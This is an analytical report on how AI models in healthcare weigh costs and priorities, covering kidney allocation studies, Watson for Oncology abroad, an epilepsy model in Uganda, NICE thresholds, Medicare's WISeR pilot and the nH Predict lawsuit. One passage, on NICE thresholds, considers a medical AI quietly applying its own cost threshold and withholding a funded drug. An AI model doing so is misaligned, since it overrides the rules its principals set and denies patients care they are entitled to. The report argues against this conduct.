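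The results probably differ from those of the earlier kidney study because the cases were different. In Dickerson and colleagues' scenarios, a model could treat heavy drinking as a sign that the transplant would do less good. Hosseini and colleagues told the models that the behaviour's medical effects were equal, so blame was the only reason left to prefer one patient. Changing the random option to "flip a coin" didn't alter the result, so the wording probably doesn't explain the difference. The two studies also tested different models, and a few in the later one didn't randomise. Llama 4 Scout, for example, almost always chose the patient without the harmful habit.

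The models' choices also depended more than people's did on what the patient could have known. Models without extended reasoning chose the other patient in 37% of cases when the patient had known the risks, but in 13% when the patient had no access to that information. People's judgements barely changed. The models' approach would be more lenient towards patients from places with poor health education.

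Disagreeing with most people isn't necessarily a mistake, and many ethicists would defend giving both patients an equal chance. But a lottery is also a way of setting priorities. A clinician could also easily misjudge what the model will do, because after seeing it assign responsibility to one patient, they might expect it to choose the other for the kidney.

### Giving a model a price

The cost study, VALUEPRISM and the kidney experiments measured how much care models recommend, which values their choices favour and whom they put first. They didn't require models to work within a national budget or a threshold per QALY, so they don't show what models would give up to pay for the care they recommend. For example, a model that always favours the younger of two patients could still recommend a $3,000 scan for both.

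*Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an AI system that learned to diagnose patients while losing points for each test it ordered. The penalty for most tests was between 0 and 1 point. When the researchers raised the penalty for a complete blood count to 10 points and retrained the system, it ordered the test in 2.5% of cases, down from 19.2%. Its diagnostic score fell from 84.1 to 81.9 out of 100. A version of the score that gives every disease equal weight fell further, from 81.3 to 77.8, which suggests that performance dropped more on less common diseases.

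The penalty works like C/k in the earlier formula, since making a test ten times as expensive has the same effect as dividing the threshold by ten. The experiment shows that a system can learn to respond to a price, and that doing so can reduce its accuracy. But the researchers set the price artificially high to see whether the system would react, and it didn't represent what a blood count costs any real health system.

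Researchers could estimate the threshold implied by a model's advice by varying the price of a treatment. The invented medicine for the man with a 15% probability of illness had an expected gain of 0.01075 QALYs. If a model given these facts recommended the medicine at any price up to $1,075 and advised against it above that, its advice would imply a k of $100,000. If it recommended the medicine at every price, cost would have no effect on its advice. Mentioning a price might itself cause the model to take cost into account, so the researchers should also present the case without one and check whether the reply includes a question about what the medicine costs.

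## Whether models can be adapted to a health system, and whether it helps

A deployer that dislikes a model's default priorities can try to change them. IBM's Watson for Oncology is an early example of a system whose defaults fit some of its buyers badly. Oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it, IBM sold it abroad, and by 2018 more than 70 medical institutions in China were using it. McDougall criticised it for neglecting patients' wishes, and hospitals in Asia also had to deal with a treatment ranking based on the drugs, insurance and habits of one American hospital.

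### Watson's record outside New York

Researchers usually tested Watson by checking whether its green or amber options included the treatment that local doctors had chosen. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 of these studies. Agreement varied widely. In one Chinese study, it ranged from 12% for stomach cancer to 96% for ovarian cancer, though those groups had only 42 and 24 patients.

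The table combines figures from the review with figures from three individual studies. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) covers stomach cancer in South Korea. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) covers lung cancer. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) covers breast cancer in New Jersey.

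| Country | Cancer | Patients | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Breast | 638 | 93% |
| Thailand | Breast, lung, colon, rectal | 313 | 60% (breast) to 86% (rectal) |
| South Korea | Stomach, advanced | 65 | 88% |
| South Korea | Colorectal | 656 | 66% |
| China | Lung | 149 | 66% |
| China | Breast, after surgery | 200 | 77% |
| China | Breast, metastatic | 102 | 28% |
| United States | Breast | 88 | 88% |

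The overall rate doesn't show how often doctors preferred an amber option. In the Korean stomach cancer study, Watson's green options matched the doctors' choice in only 42% of cases. Doctors in Bangalore agreed with Watson more often than three breast cancer specialists in New Jersey did, so agreement doesn't simply fall with distance from New York. One of the three specialists had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering and picked Watson's green options in 84% of cases, compared with 75% for the other two, but the difference could be due to chance.

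### Price, approval or medicine

Disagreements about which drug works better are a different problem from disagreements about which drug a patient can get. The Chinese breast cancer study recorded why Watson and the doctors disagreed, and the patient counts here are calculated from its percentages. In 30 of the 74 disagreements about women with metastatic disease, Watson recommended a class of drugs (CDK4/6 inhibitors) that China had not yet approved, and in another four the patient refused a treatment that insurance didn't cover. Access therefore explains nearly half of these disagreements. The other 40 concerned the choice of chemotherapy, most often because Watson recommended one drug and the doctors a combination. Among women who had had surgery for earlier-stage disease, reimbursement explained only nine of 46 disagreements.

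It is often hard to tell whether doctors rejected a recommendation because of money or clinical judgment. Choi and colleagues give a reason for each of the 38 cases in which doctors chose none of Watson's green options, and they attribute three to cost. But another 11 concerned chemotherapy for a type of metastatic cancer, and they say elsewhere that Korean insurance didn't cover several of Watson's regimens for it. The share due to money could therefore be from 8% to 37%. A doctor who has never been able to prescribe a regimen may come to regard the alternative as better medicine, and will then record the choice as a clinical preference. Half of the 38 disagreements were about treatment after surgery, where the Korean team preferred a drug called S-1 that American doctors did not routinely use.

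In the Chinese lung cancer study, two local practices explained 41 of the 51 disagreements. The doctors gave chemotherapy and radiotherapy one after the other when Watson recommended giving them together (34 cases), or used two Chinese-developed drugs in place of Western ones (seven cases). If Watson had accepted both practices, agreement would have risen from 66% to 93%. Liu and colleagues say that Chinese patients are often too weak to have both treatments at once, but they did not test this, so a developer who added the local practice to the accepted list would be relying on an untested explanation. Watson also gave no recommendation for 33 of the hospital's 182 patients. Counting those as failures lowers agreement from 66% to 54%.

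Better insurance coverage could also make Watson's recommendations match local practice less closely. Watson had agreed with South Korean doctors on colorectal cancer partly because their patients couldn't get the newer biologic drugs. When the country began to reimburse these drugs, doctors started prescribing them, but Watson kept recommending the older regimens. Its agreement with doctors on metastatic disease fell from 64% to 20%.

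Systems that developers built around a country's own guidelines have generally done better. Wu and colleagues report 93% agreement for a Chinese system for stomach cancer and 80% for one for breast cancer. French and Dutch systems mostly agreed with doctors in around 90% of cases. The comparison is loose, because the patients differed and a system that encodes a guideline will naturally agree with doctors who follow it. The guideline did not cover the patient in 92% of the cases where a Dutch system disagreed with doctors about colorectal cancer.

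### Fifty patients in Uganda

Building a separate system for each country is expensive, and many countries lack the detailed guidelines it would need. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt a general language model using a small number of notes from two Ugandan referral centres that treat children with epilepsy. For each visit, the model had to propose three combinations drawn from ten antiseizure drugs, and the researchers counted a success if one exactly matched the doctor's prescription.

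Neurologists who reviewed the model's reasoning found that it leaned towards Western prescribing. It recommended drugs that were hard to get locally and made too little use of those on the national formulary. One reviewer pointed out that doctors in Uganda prescribed valproate more than levetiracetam because valproate was easier to obtain. The model also tended to treat every new seizure as a failure of the drugs, when an infection might have caused it.

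The researchers' system, called MANANA, corrects such habits by changing the model's instructions without changing the model itself. During learning, one call to the model reads a patient's history and proposes three combinations. A second call compares these with the doctor's prescription and writes down a possible lesson. A third call reviews the accumulated lessons and may add a rule to the instructions, but only if at least two separate visits support it. This is meant to stop a rule from being based on one unusual patient. The researchers ran this loop 15 times on 150 visits by 50 patients.

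The resulting rules are short and readable. One is to avoid stepping up treatment after a single seizure brought on by fever, and another is to add levetiracetam before replacing carbamazepine that a patient tolerates and that partly works. A second version of the system learns a few specialised prompts instead of rules, and each prompt extracts one kind of information from the notes. The figures below are for this second version, which usually agreed with the doctors more often than the first.

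| Agreement with the doctor's prescription | First centre | Second centre |
|---|---|---|
| One of three suggestions, before learning (range over three visits) | 37–53% | 45–52% |
| One of three suggestions, after learning (range over three visits) | 77–90% | 73–84% |
| First suggestion, all cases | 70% | 75% |
| First suggestion, most confident half of cases | 90% | 95% |
| First suggestion, most confident quarter of cases | 96% | 99% |
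| One of three suggestions, visits where the drugs changed | 39% | 56% |

The lessons all came from 50 patients at the first centre, but they also worked at a second centre with different doctors and a different style of notes. Three models trained on medical text did better than the general model before it learned these lessons, but worse once it had. A system that the researchers designed by hand from the neurologists' comments matched prescriptions about as well as MANANA.

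Each round of learning produces a slightly different set of instructions. To decide which cases to pass to a specialist, the researchers kept the five sets that did best on 20 other patients and ran each new case through all of them. A drug combination gets 0.85 points when a set ranks it first, 0.11 when second and 0.04 when third, and the confidence score is a weighted average over the five sets. If the sets have equal weight and four rank valproate first and one ranks it second, the score is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.11, or about 0.70. If only two rank it first and the others leave it out, the score is 0.34, and the clinic might send the case to a neurologist. Setting the cut-off is another decision about scarce staff, because a clinic with more neurologists can require a higher score before it relies on the model.

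The bottom row of the table is a reason for caution, because most follow-up visits leave the drugs unchanged. Repeating the last prescription would have matched the doctor at 85% of later visits at the first centre and 77% at the second. In the same analysis, MANANA's three suggestions included the right combination at 82% and 84% of later visits. The cases where its confidence is highest may largely be repeat prescriptions, which need a specialist least.

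### What a matching prescription proves

Before any of this learning, two neurologists reviewed the suggestions of a model using a prompt written with clinicians' help. The researchers picked 20 patients for this review, 13 of them because the model's suggestions had not matched what those patients had been prescribed. The neurologists still found its output acceptable in 104 of 120 judgements. Many of the "errors" were evidently reasonable alternatives, and some of what MANANA learned was which of several reasonable options Ugandan doctors tend to choose.

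Those choices reflect what is in stock, what families can afford and how soon a child can come back, as well as the doctor's view of what is best. Rajesh and colleagues acknowledge that a model which matches local practice may also learn the resource constraints that shape it. A match can't show that anyone in Uganda considered those constraints fair. If doctors offered a more expensive drug mainly to families who looked able to pay, MANANA could learn to do the same.

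A ministry can at least inspect written rules and delete those it rejects, but a rule can also go beyond what the records contain. Another method the researchers tested rewrote its instructions freely after each batch. It produced text resembling a clinical guideline, with dose ranges, assumptions about stock and a ranking of drugs by cost, although its only feedback was the list of drugs each doctor had prescribed. An official reading that text could easily mistake the model's guesses for local policy. One of the neurologists suggested a more direct approach, in which the clinic tells the model before each visit which drugs are available and affordable. That would keep temporary shortages separate from medical preferences, and staff could correct the information the same day.

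### Telling a model what to value

A deployer can state priorities instead of inferring them from old records. Prompts that asked for cheaper care lowered the cost of models' plans, but these still cost more than the doctors' plans. Tests with other values have also had partial success.

Basu gave four models two cases, a patient having chemotherapy and a patient with chest discomfort, and added a sentence about what the patient wanted, such as that they valued quality of life over length of life or needed a cheaper option. Each model rated its own recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Depending on the model, a stated preference moved the rating by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible change. (The paper also gives a range of 3% to 7%, which doesn't fit its own index.) With no preference stated, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude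 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. This 1.5-point gap is larger than the average effect of a stated preference, so a clinic's choice between these models could change the recommendation more than the patient's preference does.

Eight of the statements should have pushed the rating in a particular direction. DeepSeek-R1's rating moved in the expected direction for all eight, Claude's and GPT-5.2's for six, and Gemini's for five. Basu then tried six ways of improving GPT-5.2's response on the heart case. Making it score each treatment against several criteria raised the number of shifts in the expected direction from four out of eight to five. Making it list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the average shift. None of these differences was larger than chance could explain.

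A small shift can be appropriate, since someone with chest discomfort may need the same urgent tests whether or not they like hospitals. Nobody checked the models' ratings against a clinician's. The experiment also used only two cases, which is too few to estimate the usual size of the gap between acknowledging a preference and acting on it.

Worked examples are another way to convey priorities. In the 2024 experiment in which Kohane judged which of two patients should get the next free appointment, three models first chose for 200 pairs unaided, then repeated the task after reading Kohane's decisions on 100 other pairs. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree.

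| Model | Before examples | After examples | When told to rank by QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The examples helped one model and apparently made the other two worse, although results varied a good deal when Kohane repeated the same test. The models did far better when the patients came from groups of clearly different severity. In those cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with Kohane every time, without examples. It could easily apply a rule such as "heart failure before controlled cholesterol". The difficult decisions were between patients whose severity was similar, where a health system's particular priorities make a difference.

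The last column is hard to interpret because Kohane had not ranked patients by QALYs, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly might still have disagreed with those judgements. The instruction also gave the models little basis for choosing between patients, since seeing a patient one day later rarely changes how many healthy years they can expect. A ministry that tells a model to "maximise QALYs" could have the same problem if the choice is about tomorrow's appointments.

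These models are now old, and training on thousands of examples produced clearer gains in the later kidney experiments. But both of Kohane's negative results suggest that adding examples or a principle to the instructions can move a model away from the priorities it was supposed to learn. A deployer who makes such a change needs to test the model again on separate cases.

### Choosing a cut-off for tuberculosis

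Tuberculosis programmes can adapt software that reads chest X-rays by changing its cut-off score. The software scores each X-ray, often from 0 to 100, for how strongly it suggests tuberculosis. People who score above the cut-off get a confirmatory test, usually a rapid molecular test of their sputum. Since 2021, WHO recommendations have allowed programmes to use such software in place of a human reader when they screen people aged 15 or over. WHO expects each programme to calibrate its own cut-off and has published a toolkit to help. One reason is that the same score can mean different things in different products and populations. For example, scars from an old, cured infection can raise a person's score.

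The other reason is that programmes can afford different numbers of tests. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis, and its confirmatory test is always right. All the figures here are invented.

| Cut-off | Cases found | Cases missed | Confirmatory tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 75 | 25 | 570 |
| 50 | 90 | 10 | 1,575 |
| 30 | 95 | 5 | 3,065 |

Lowering the cut-off from 70 to 50 finds 15 more people but requires 1,005 more tests. If a test costs $10, each extra case costs $670 to find. Going from 50 to 30 finds only five more people, at $2,980 each. If finding a case adds five QALYs on average, the two steps cost $134 and $596 per QALY, excluding treatment costs. Under the cost-effectiveness thresholds that Pichon-Riviere and colleagues estimate, Kenya ($612) should choose a cut-off of 30, India ($487) should choose 50, and the Democratic Republic of the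 Congo ($87) should choose 70. Counting the infections that early treatment prevents would favour lower cut-offs everywhere. However, a programme with only 600 test cartridges would have to use 70 whatever its cost-effectiveness threshold.

Under this arrangement, the developer supplies the score, and the programme decides how many missed cases it will accept to save a test. Anyone can read that number and argue about it. But to choose it well, the programme has to run the software on a sample of its own population and give confirmatory tests to some people with low scores. Otherwise it can't know how many cases it misses. It has to repeat this when the developer updates the software, because the new version may score the same X-rays differently.

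### Whether patients gain

Fitting a model to local priorities is worthwhile only if the model's advice improves care. Studies of Watson provide little evidence that its advice did. In a Chinese study of 235 people with stomach cancer, those whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived for 30 months on average, compared with 16 for the others. But doctors may have departed from the advice because a patient was frail, and patients who couldn't pay for the recommended drugs may have been worse off in other ways. Wu and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a colorectal cancer study, in which advanced disease was associated with both lower agreement with Watson and shorter survival.

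McNamara and colleagues, some of whom worked for IBM, found that Watson strongly influenced oncologists who didn't specialise in breast cancer. These doctors chose a green or amber treatment in 76% of cases on their own and 95% after seeing Watson's list. They changed their minds in about 39% of cases, compared with 6% for breast cancer specialists. Because McNamara and colleagues counted a move towards Watson's list as an improvement, their results can't show that non-specialists are right to follow it. Badly chosen defaults would most affect clinics with no specialists.

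A randomised trial at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, tested whether a language model helped patients. Penda had built the model into its electronic records to warn clinicians about possible mistakes during a visit. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and found no measurable difference in its primary outcome between those whose clinicians had the tool and those whose clinicians did not. A trial of that size could still miss a small benefit. If the outcome affected 5% of patients, and the trial had assigned patients individually to two equal groups, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 0.9 percentage points in either direction, so the trial might miss a real benefit to one patient in 200.

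The result is still disappointing, because Robert Korom and colleagues had reported in 2025 that Penda clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That study covered 39,849 visits, and independent physicians judged the errors from the written records. Fewer errors in the records do not necessarily mean healthier patients, because many people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can also make their care look better than it was.

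*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* compared both kinds of judgement on the care plans that health workers revised after reading a model's comments. The study covered 21 health workers and 660 patients at two clinics in the city of Kano, Nigeria. The researchers had piloted the prompt extensively to keep the advice short and avoid excessive laboratory testing. The health workers said the model helped them give better care in 95% of visits.

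The on-site physicians who treated the patients saw little or no improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the plans that health workers had written unaided. With the model's comments, that share was only about one percentage point lower, a difference well within the range of chance. There was clearer evidence that the share of plans leaving out a needed drug fell by 2.5 points from 38%, and that tests the physicians thought useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. There was also weak evidence that slightly fewer plans could have done severe harm.

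Three academic physicians later reviewed the notes of 59 of these patients without meeting them. They judged that the model's comments reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. For the same patients, the on-site physicians' ratings showed a fall of four points, which could have been chance. The researchers had picked patients whose plans the on-site physicians rated as very harmful, or as much better or worse after the comments, so the figures don't apply to the clinics as a whole, but they are still useful for comparing the two groups of reviewers.

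Much of it seems to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. The academic physicians had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, while the on-site physicians had spoken to the patients and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would succeed. We can't tell from the study who was right. This matters a great deal for a health system with little money, since only the first explanation would justify spending more on these patients.

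Health workers also did little to filter out bad advice. The model made nearly four recommendations per patient, and those on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's choice as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap.

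The testing figures give some idea of the effect on costs.

| Share of patients given a test for | Health worker alone | After the model's comments | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 54% | 50% | 24% |
| Urinary tract infection | 8% | 12% | 4% |
| Anaemia | 9% | 15% | 5% |

The comments led to fewer malaria tests and more of the other two, with no significant increase in the number of cases found. Even after a pilot aimed at restraint, the assisted plans included at least twice as many of each test as the physicians' plans. Only the physicians' plans determined patients' care in this study, so the extra tests added no cost, but someone would have to pay for them in a clinic that acted on the advice.

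The software and the time spent reading its comments also cost money. If they cost a hypothetical $0.50 a visit, the tool would have to produce about seven hours of full health per visit to be good value at Kenya's estimated threshold, and about two days at the Congolese one. If the tool doesn't improve patients' health, it is worth having only where it saves the clinic at least $0.50 a visit on something else.

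## Who may legitimately set the tradeoffs

A clinic can adapt a model to local priorities only after somebody has decided what those priorities are. Ministries, hospitals, insurers, software companies and foundations all influence that decision. A minister's influence comes from an election, an insurer's from a contract with its members, and a developer's from having built the software. These differences matter most to patients who lose out, because they need to know who made the decision and how to challenge it.

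### What an elected minister can decide

British ministers can now direct NICE on its cost-effectiveness threshold. As part of a trade deal, they raised it to between two and three times the measured opportunity cost of about £13,000 per QALY. NICE defends the ministers' role, saying that in a tax-funded service "it is right that government decides on the level of health spend". Economists can estimate how much health the NHS gives up when it buys a new drug, but they have no special authority to say how much health a country should give up for jobs or exports. Parliament makes similar tradeoffs when it funds museums and railways with money that hospitals could use, and voters who dislike the balance can remove the government.

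But NICE's sentence is about the level of spending, which is a separate decision from where to set the threshold. A minister who adds £1 billion to the NHS budget leaves taxpayers with less to spend on other things, but one who raises the threshold without raising the budget decides that some NHS patients will get less care, without saying which ones. A woman whose hip operation slips from March to June as a result will never learn that the price of a cancer drug contributed to the delay, so she can't object.

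Vallejo-Torres and colleagues make this case for the economists. They point out that NICE's manual tells committees to consider the care that a new technology displaces. Before NICE began giving extra weight to severe illness in 2022, it reviewed its methods at length and consulted the public. NICE had also considered giving extra credit for innovation, but a review concluded that this lacked moral and empirical justification. The trade deal reintroduces much the same consideration through the threshold. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues warn that if analysts must compare their careful estimates with a negotiated number, the analysis becomes "performative rather than informative".

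They also expect companies to raise prices towards the new limit. Suppose a drug adds 0.5 QALYs. The NHS would pay up to £15,000 for it at £30,000 per QALY, and up to £17,500 at £35,000 per QALY. If the company charges the maximum in both cases, the extra £2,500 gives the patient no additional benefit and displaces care that would have given other people about 0.19 QALYs.

However, one of the economists' figures weakens the case for leaving the matter to NICE. They cite an estimate that the new drugs the NHS funded between 2000 and 2020 caused a net loss of about 1.25 million QALYs. Ministers weren't setting the threshold during that period. NICE's independence protected its threshold range from drug companies and foreign governments, but the range was still too high on the economists' own evidence.

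Ministers therefore have the better claim to set what the NHS will pay. Their claim would be stronger if they had published the analysis behind the deal, because a government that trades health for exports should say how much health it expects to lose and how much it expects exports to grow. Their authority covers only the price, so they can decide that the NHS will pay £35,000 for a QALY, but how many QALYs that money would have produced elsewhere is a question of fact.

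### When the official figure and the measured one disagree

A medical AI should use these two numbers for different purposes. Suppose a doctor in Leeds asks about a drug that NICE has recommended at £28,000 per QALY, and the drug would give the patient 0.5 QALYs for £14,000. At the economists' figure of £13,000 per QALY, the same money would have produced about 1.08 QALYs for other patients, so funding the drug means a net loss of 0.58. The AI should still recommend the drug if it suits the patient. The NHS has to fund it, and an AI that used the economists' figure instead, without saying so, would deny the patient a legal entitlement on the authority of a software company. The patient could appeal against a decision by NICE, but would have no way to appeal against the AI's failure to mention the drug.

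If the estimate is right, the AI would then help to cause a loss that it had good reason to expect, and would do so thousands of times. But refusing the drug in one consultation is a poor way to prevent that loss, because the doctor cannot send the £14,000 to the hip surgeons. People who can move the money do need the measured figure. If a hospital manager, a NICE committee or a member of Parliament asks whether the drug is a good use of NHS funds, the AI should give both numbers and the health that the difference implies. For 10,000 such patients, the net loss would be about 5,800 QALYs. Recording these totals for Parliament would do more for the unseen patients than refusing drugs on their behalf.

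NICE introduced the new range only for technology appraisals, a limit that a model could easily miss. An AI therefore shouldn't use the official £35,000 figure to justify a longer appointment or a new blood test in a clinical guideline. When a local manager is choosing between two services and no official threshold applies, the measured figure is the better guide, provided the AI gives the figure's source and uncertainty.

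### Whom a hospital's AI works for

Hospitals and insurers also make choices about scarce resources, but they have money at stake. In *Healthcare's Alignment Problem* (2026), Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, describes this as an example of what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which an agent makes decisions for someone whose goals the agent doesn't fully share. The agent used to be the doctor, and Wachter expects it will increasingly be an AI.

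Wachter imagines a 45-year-old man who has had back pain for a week. He has no fever, no nerve symptoms and no history of cancer or injury. Guidelines advise against an MRI because the scan is costly and more likely to find a harmless abnormality than a serious one. An AI tuned to protect the hospital from lawsuits might recommend it anyway. An AI tuned to increase the hospital's income might do the same, as in a similar case from the proposal for VIM labels.

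This example is easier than it looks because the scan is bad value for the public and probably bad for the man. No theory of fair rationing would support it, and a hospital has no right to build that preference into its AI. Wachter considers another case more important. A new Alzheimer's drug slows the disease by several months and costs $250,000 a year. An AI that recommends anything that benefits the patient will always recommend it, but Wachter thinks it would be foolish for a country with tens of millions of uninsured people to pay for it. Financial incentives can also lead an AI to recommend too little care. A 58-year-old woman with obesity and early signs of diabetes might do much better on one of the new weight-loss drugs, but an AI tuned to her insurer's interests might not recommend it.

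Wachter doesn't think any default will be comfortable. Serving each patient without limit leads towards bankruptcy, while an AI that weighed cost-effectiveness would bring back talk of "death panels" within a week. *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Wachter thinks the AI should be transparent, offering the clinician several recommendations and explaining the tradeoffs of each.

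That would help a doctor notice the choice. For the man with back pain, though, listing the scan as one of several options might make it look more reasonable than the guidelines do. For the Alzheimer's drug, the doctor would see the tradeoff clearly but still have no mandate to settle it for taxpayers. The order of the list would matter too. Wachter uses an AI tool on a phone several times a day, and notes that it can't yet prepare orders in the hospital's own records. Once such tools can, the first option may go ahead unless somebody objects.

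A hospital has a good claim to decide matters for which it is directly accountable, such as how many alerts its nurses can handle or which of two equivalent drugs to stock. Even there, the choice may be hard to see. Owens and Bettelheim recall a widely used hospital algorithm that treated past spending as a sign of need. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on others with the same illnesses, the algorithm could pass over Black patients who were sicker and needed more care. No hospital board had voted to give them lower priority. Outside researchers found the fault, and the developers then worked with them to reduce it.

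### Medicare's WISeR pilot

American insurers have long used prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. Traditional Medicare rarely required it. On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, above all steroid injections into the spine for back pain. Technology companies review the requests, and CMS encourages them to use AI. A doctor can skip the request, but a company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

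WISeR does not use a cost-per-QALY threshold, which American law would forbid. The companies are supposed to apply Medicare's existing coverage rules, but the way they are paid is controversial. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company earns money for a refusal. CMS calculates the payment by taking the average Medicare spending on the service in that region, applying a discount and a percentage rate, and adjusting the result for the company's accuracy and speed. At a hypothetical net rate of 15%, a company would earn $150 for refusing a $1,000 injection and nothing for approving it. By contrast, the contractors that normally review Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide.

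In its defence, CMS says a licensed clinician must review every refusal and that it audits the companies' decisions. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense. The company gets at most one payment per patient for each service, and loses it if a resubmission or appeal succeeds. The Senate Finance Committee (2026), in a background paper for an attempt to repeal the pilot, objects that companies often meet the three-day deadline with a quick refusal, which forces the doctor to apply again. Under the payment rules, a company gains from a quick refusal only if the doctor gives up.

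Much therefore depends on how often doctors and patients give up. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026) reports that in Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, patients or doctors appealed only about 12% of refusals in 2023, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. At those rates, appeals would reverse about one refusal in ten, and a WISeR company would keep its payment for the other nine. Free resubmission may make challenges more common under WISeR, but they are still a weak safeguard because they depend on sick people filling in forms.

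A first measure of the effect comes from a *JAMA* study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, which covered the pilot's first six months. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the raw changes from that study.

| Service | Change in the six states | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections into the spine | −7% | +14% |
| Other services under review | −22% | −4% |
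| Services that CMS planned to include but did not | −2% | +5% |

After adjustment for earlier trends, patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer spinal injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other reviewed services. The bottom row provides a check, and the difference there was not statistically significant, which suggests that the reviews caused most of the fall. But the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, as Neprash says in Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026).

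Some of the missing injections may only have been delayed. If WISeR had refused nobody and delayed every injection by four weeks, the injections due in the last four of the study's 26 weeks would have fallen outside it, and use would have appeared 15% lower. A constant delay can't explain the whole drop, because it would have lowered use only in the first three months, and use stayed below expectations in the next three, although by less. But delays were common. A survey of 16 hospitals in Washington found that procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who usually drives two and a half hours for his injection, says he arrived to learn that he needed approval, drove home, and returned about a month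 later.

### Seeing and contesting a refusal

CMS answers to Congress and, through it, to voters, so WISeR has a better claim to democratic legitimacy than an insurer's private rules, though its launch did little to support that claim. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, said CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. The health department had treated the notice that launched WISeR as guidance, which it believed did not have to be submitted. GAO replied that the notice changed procedures in ways that could affect whether Medicare pays a claim, even if the coverage rules stayed the same.

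The public learned mainly through a lawsuit how Medicare's AI prior authorization pilot was working. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes how the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records and published about 1,000 pages in September. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports 5,944 refusals and one wait of 83 days. We can't tell from the number of refusals whether the companies were too strict without also knowing how many requests they received and why they refused the ones they did.

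Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes a later batch of letters from CMS. The agency found 459 cases in New Jersey awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, and in Arizona the company had sent no decision letters at all. In Washington, doctors complained of blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned the company's pattern of refusals. Nobody can appeal effectively against a blank letter, however good the appeal procedure is. The New Jersey company took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes, and the Arizona company said its problems were technical and hadn't affected clinical review. To CMS's credit, the letters also show a public agency noticing failures within weeks and threatening to withhold money.

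In July the Senate voted 50 to 46, on party lines, against taking up a repeal of Medicare's prior authorization pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A Republican-led House committee had approved a bill to cut off the pilot's funding a month earlier, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

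### nH Predict and the clinician's signature

The best-known lawsuit over AI and insurance coverage concerns nH Predict, a program from a subsidiary of UnitedHealth. It predicts how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. His UnitedHealth plan paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, and his estate sued in November 2023.

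The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth used the program's prediction in place of doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let the breach of contract claims go ahead, and UnitedHealth has since had to hand over internal documents. As of late September 2026, the court had not decided whether the allegations are true. Humana faces a similar case, and Cigna faces one over a different system.

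The "90% error rate" often quoted for nH Predict is the share of appeals that succeeded, according to Potter, a prominent critic of the insurance industry. The complaint says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so 1,000 refusals would lead to about two appeals and roughly two reversals. The other 998 refusals could be mostly right or mostly wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate is probably below 90%, but no one outside the company can say by how much.

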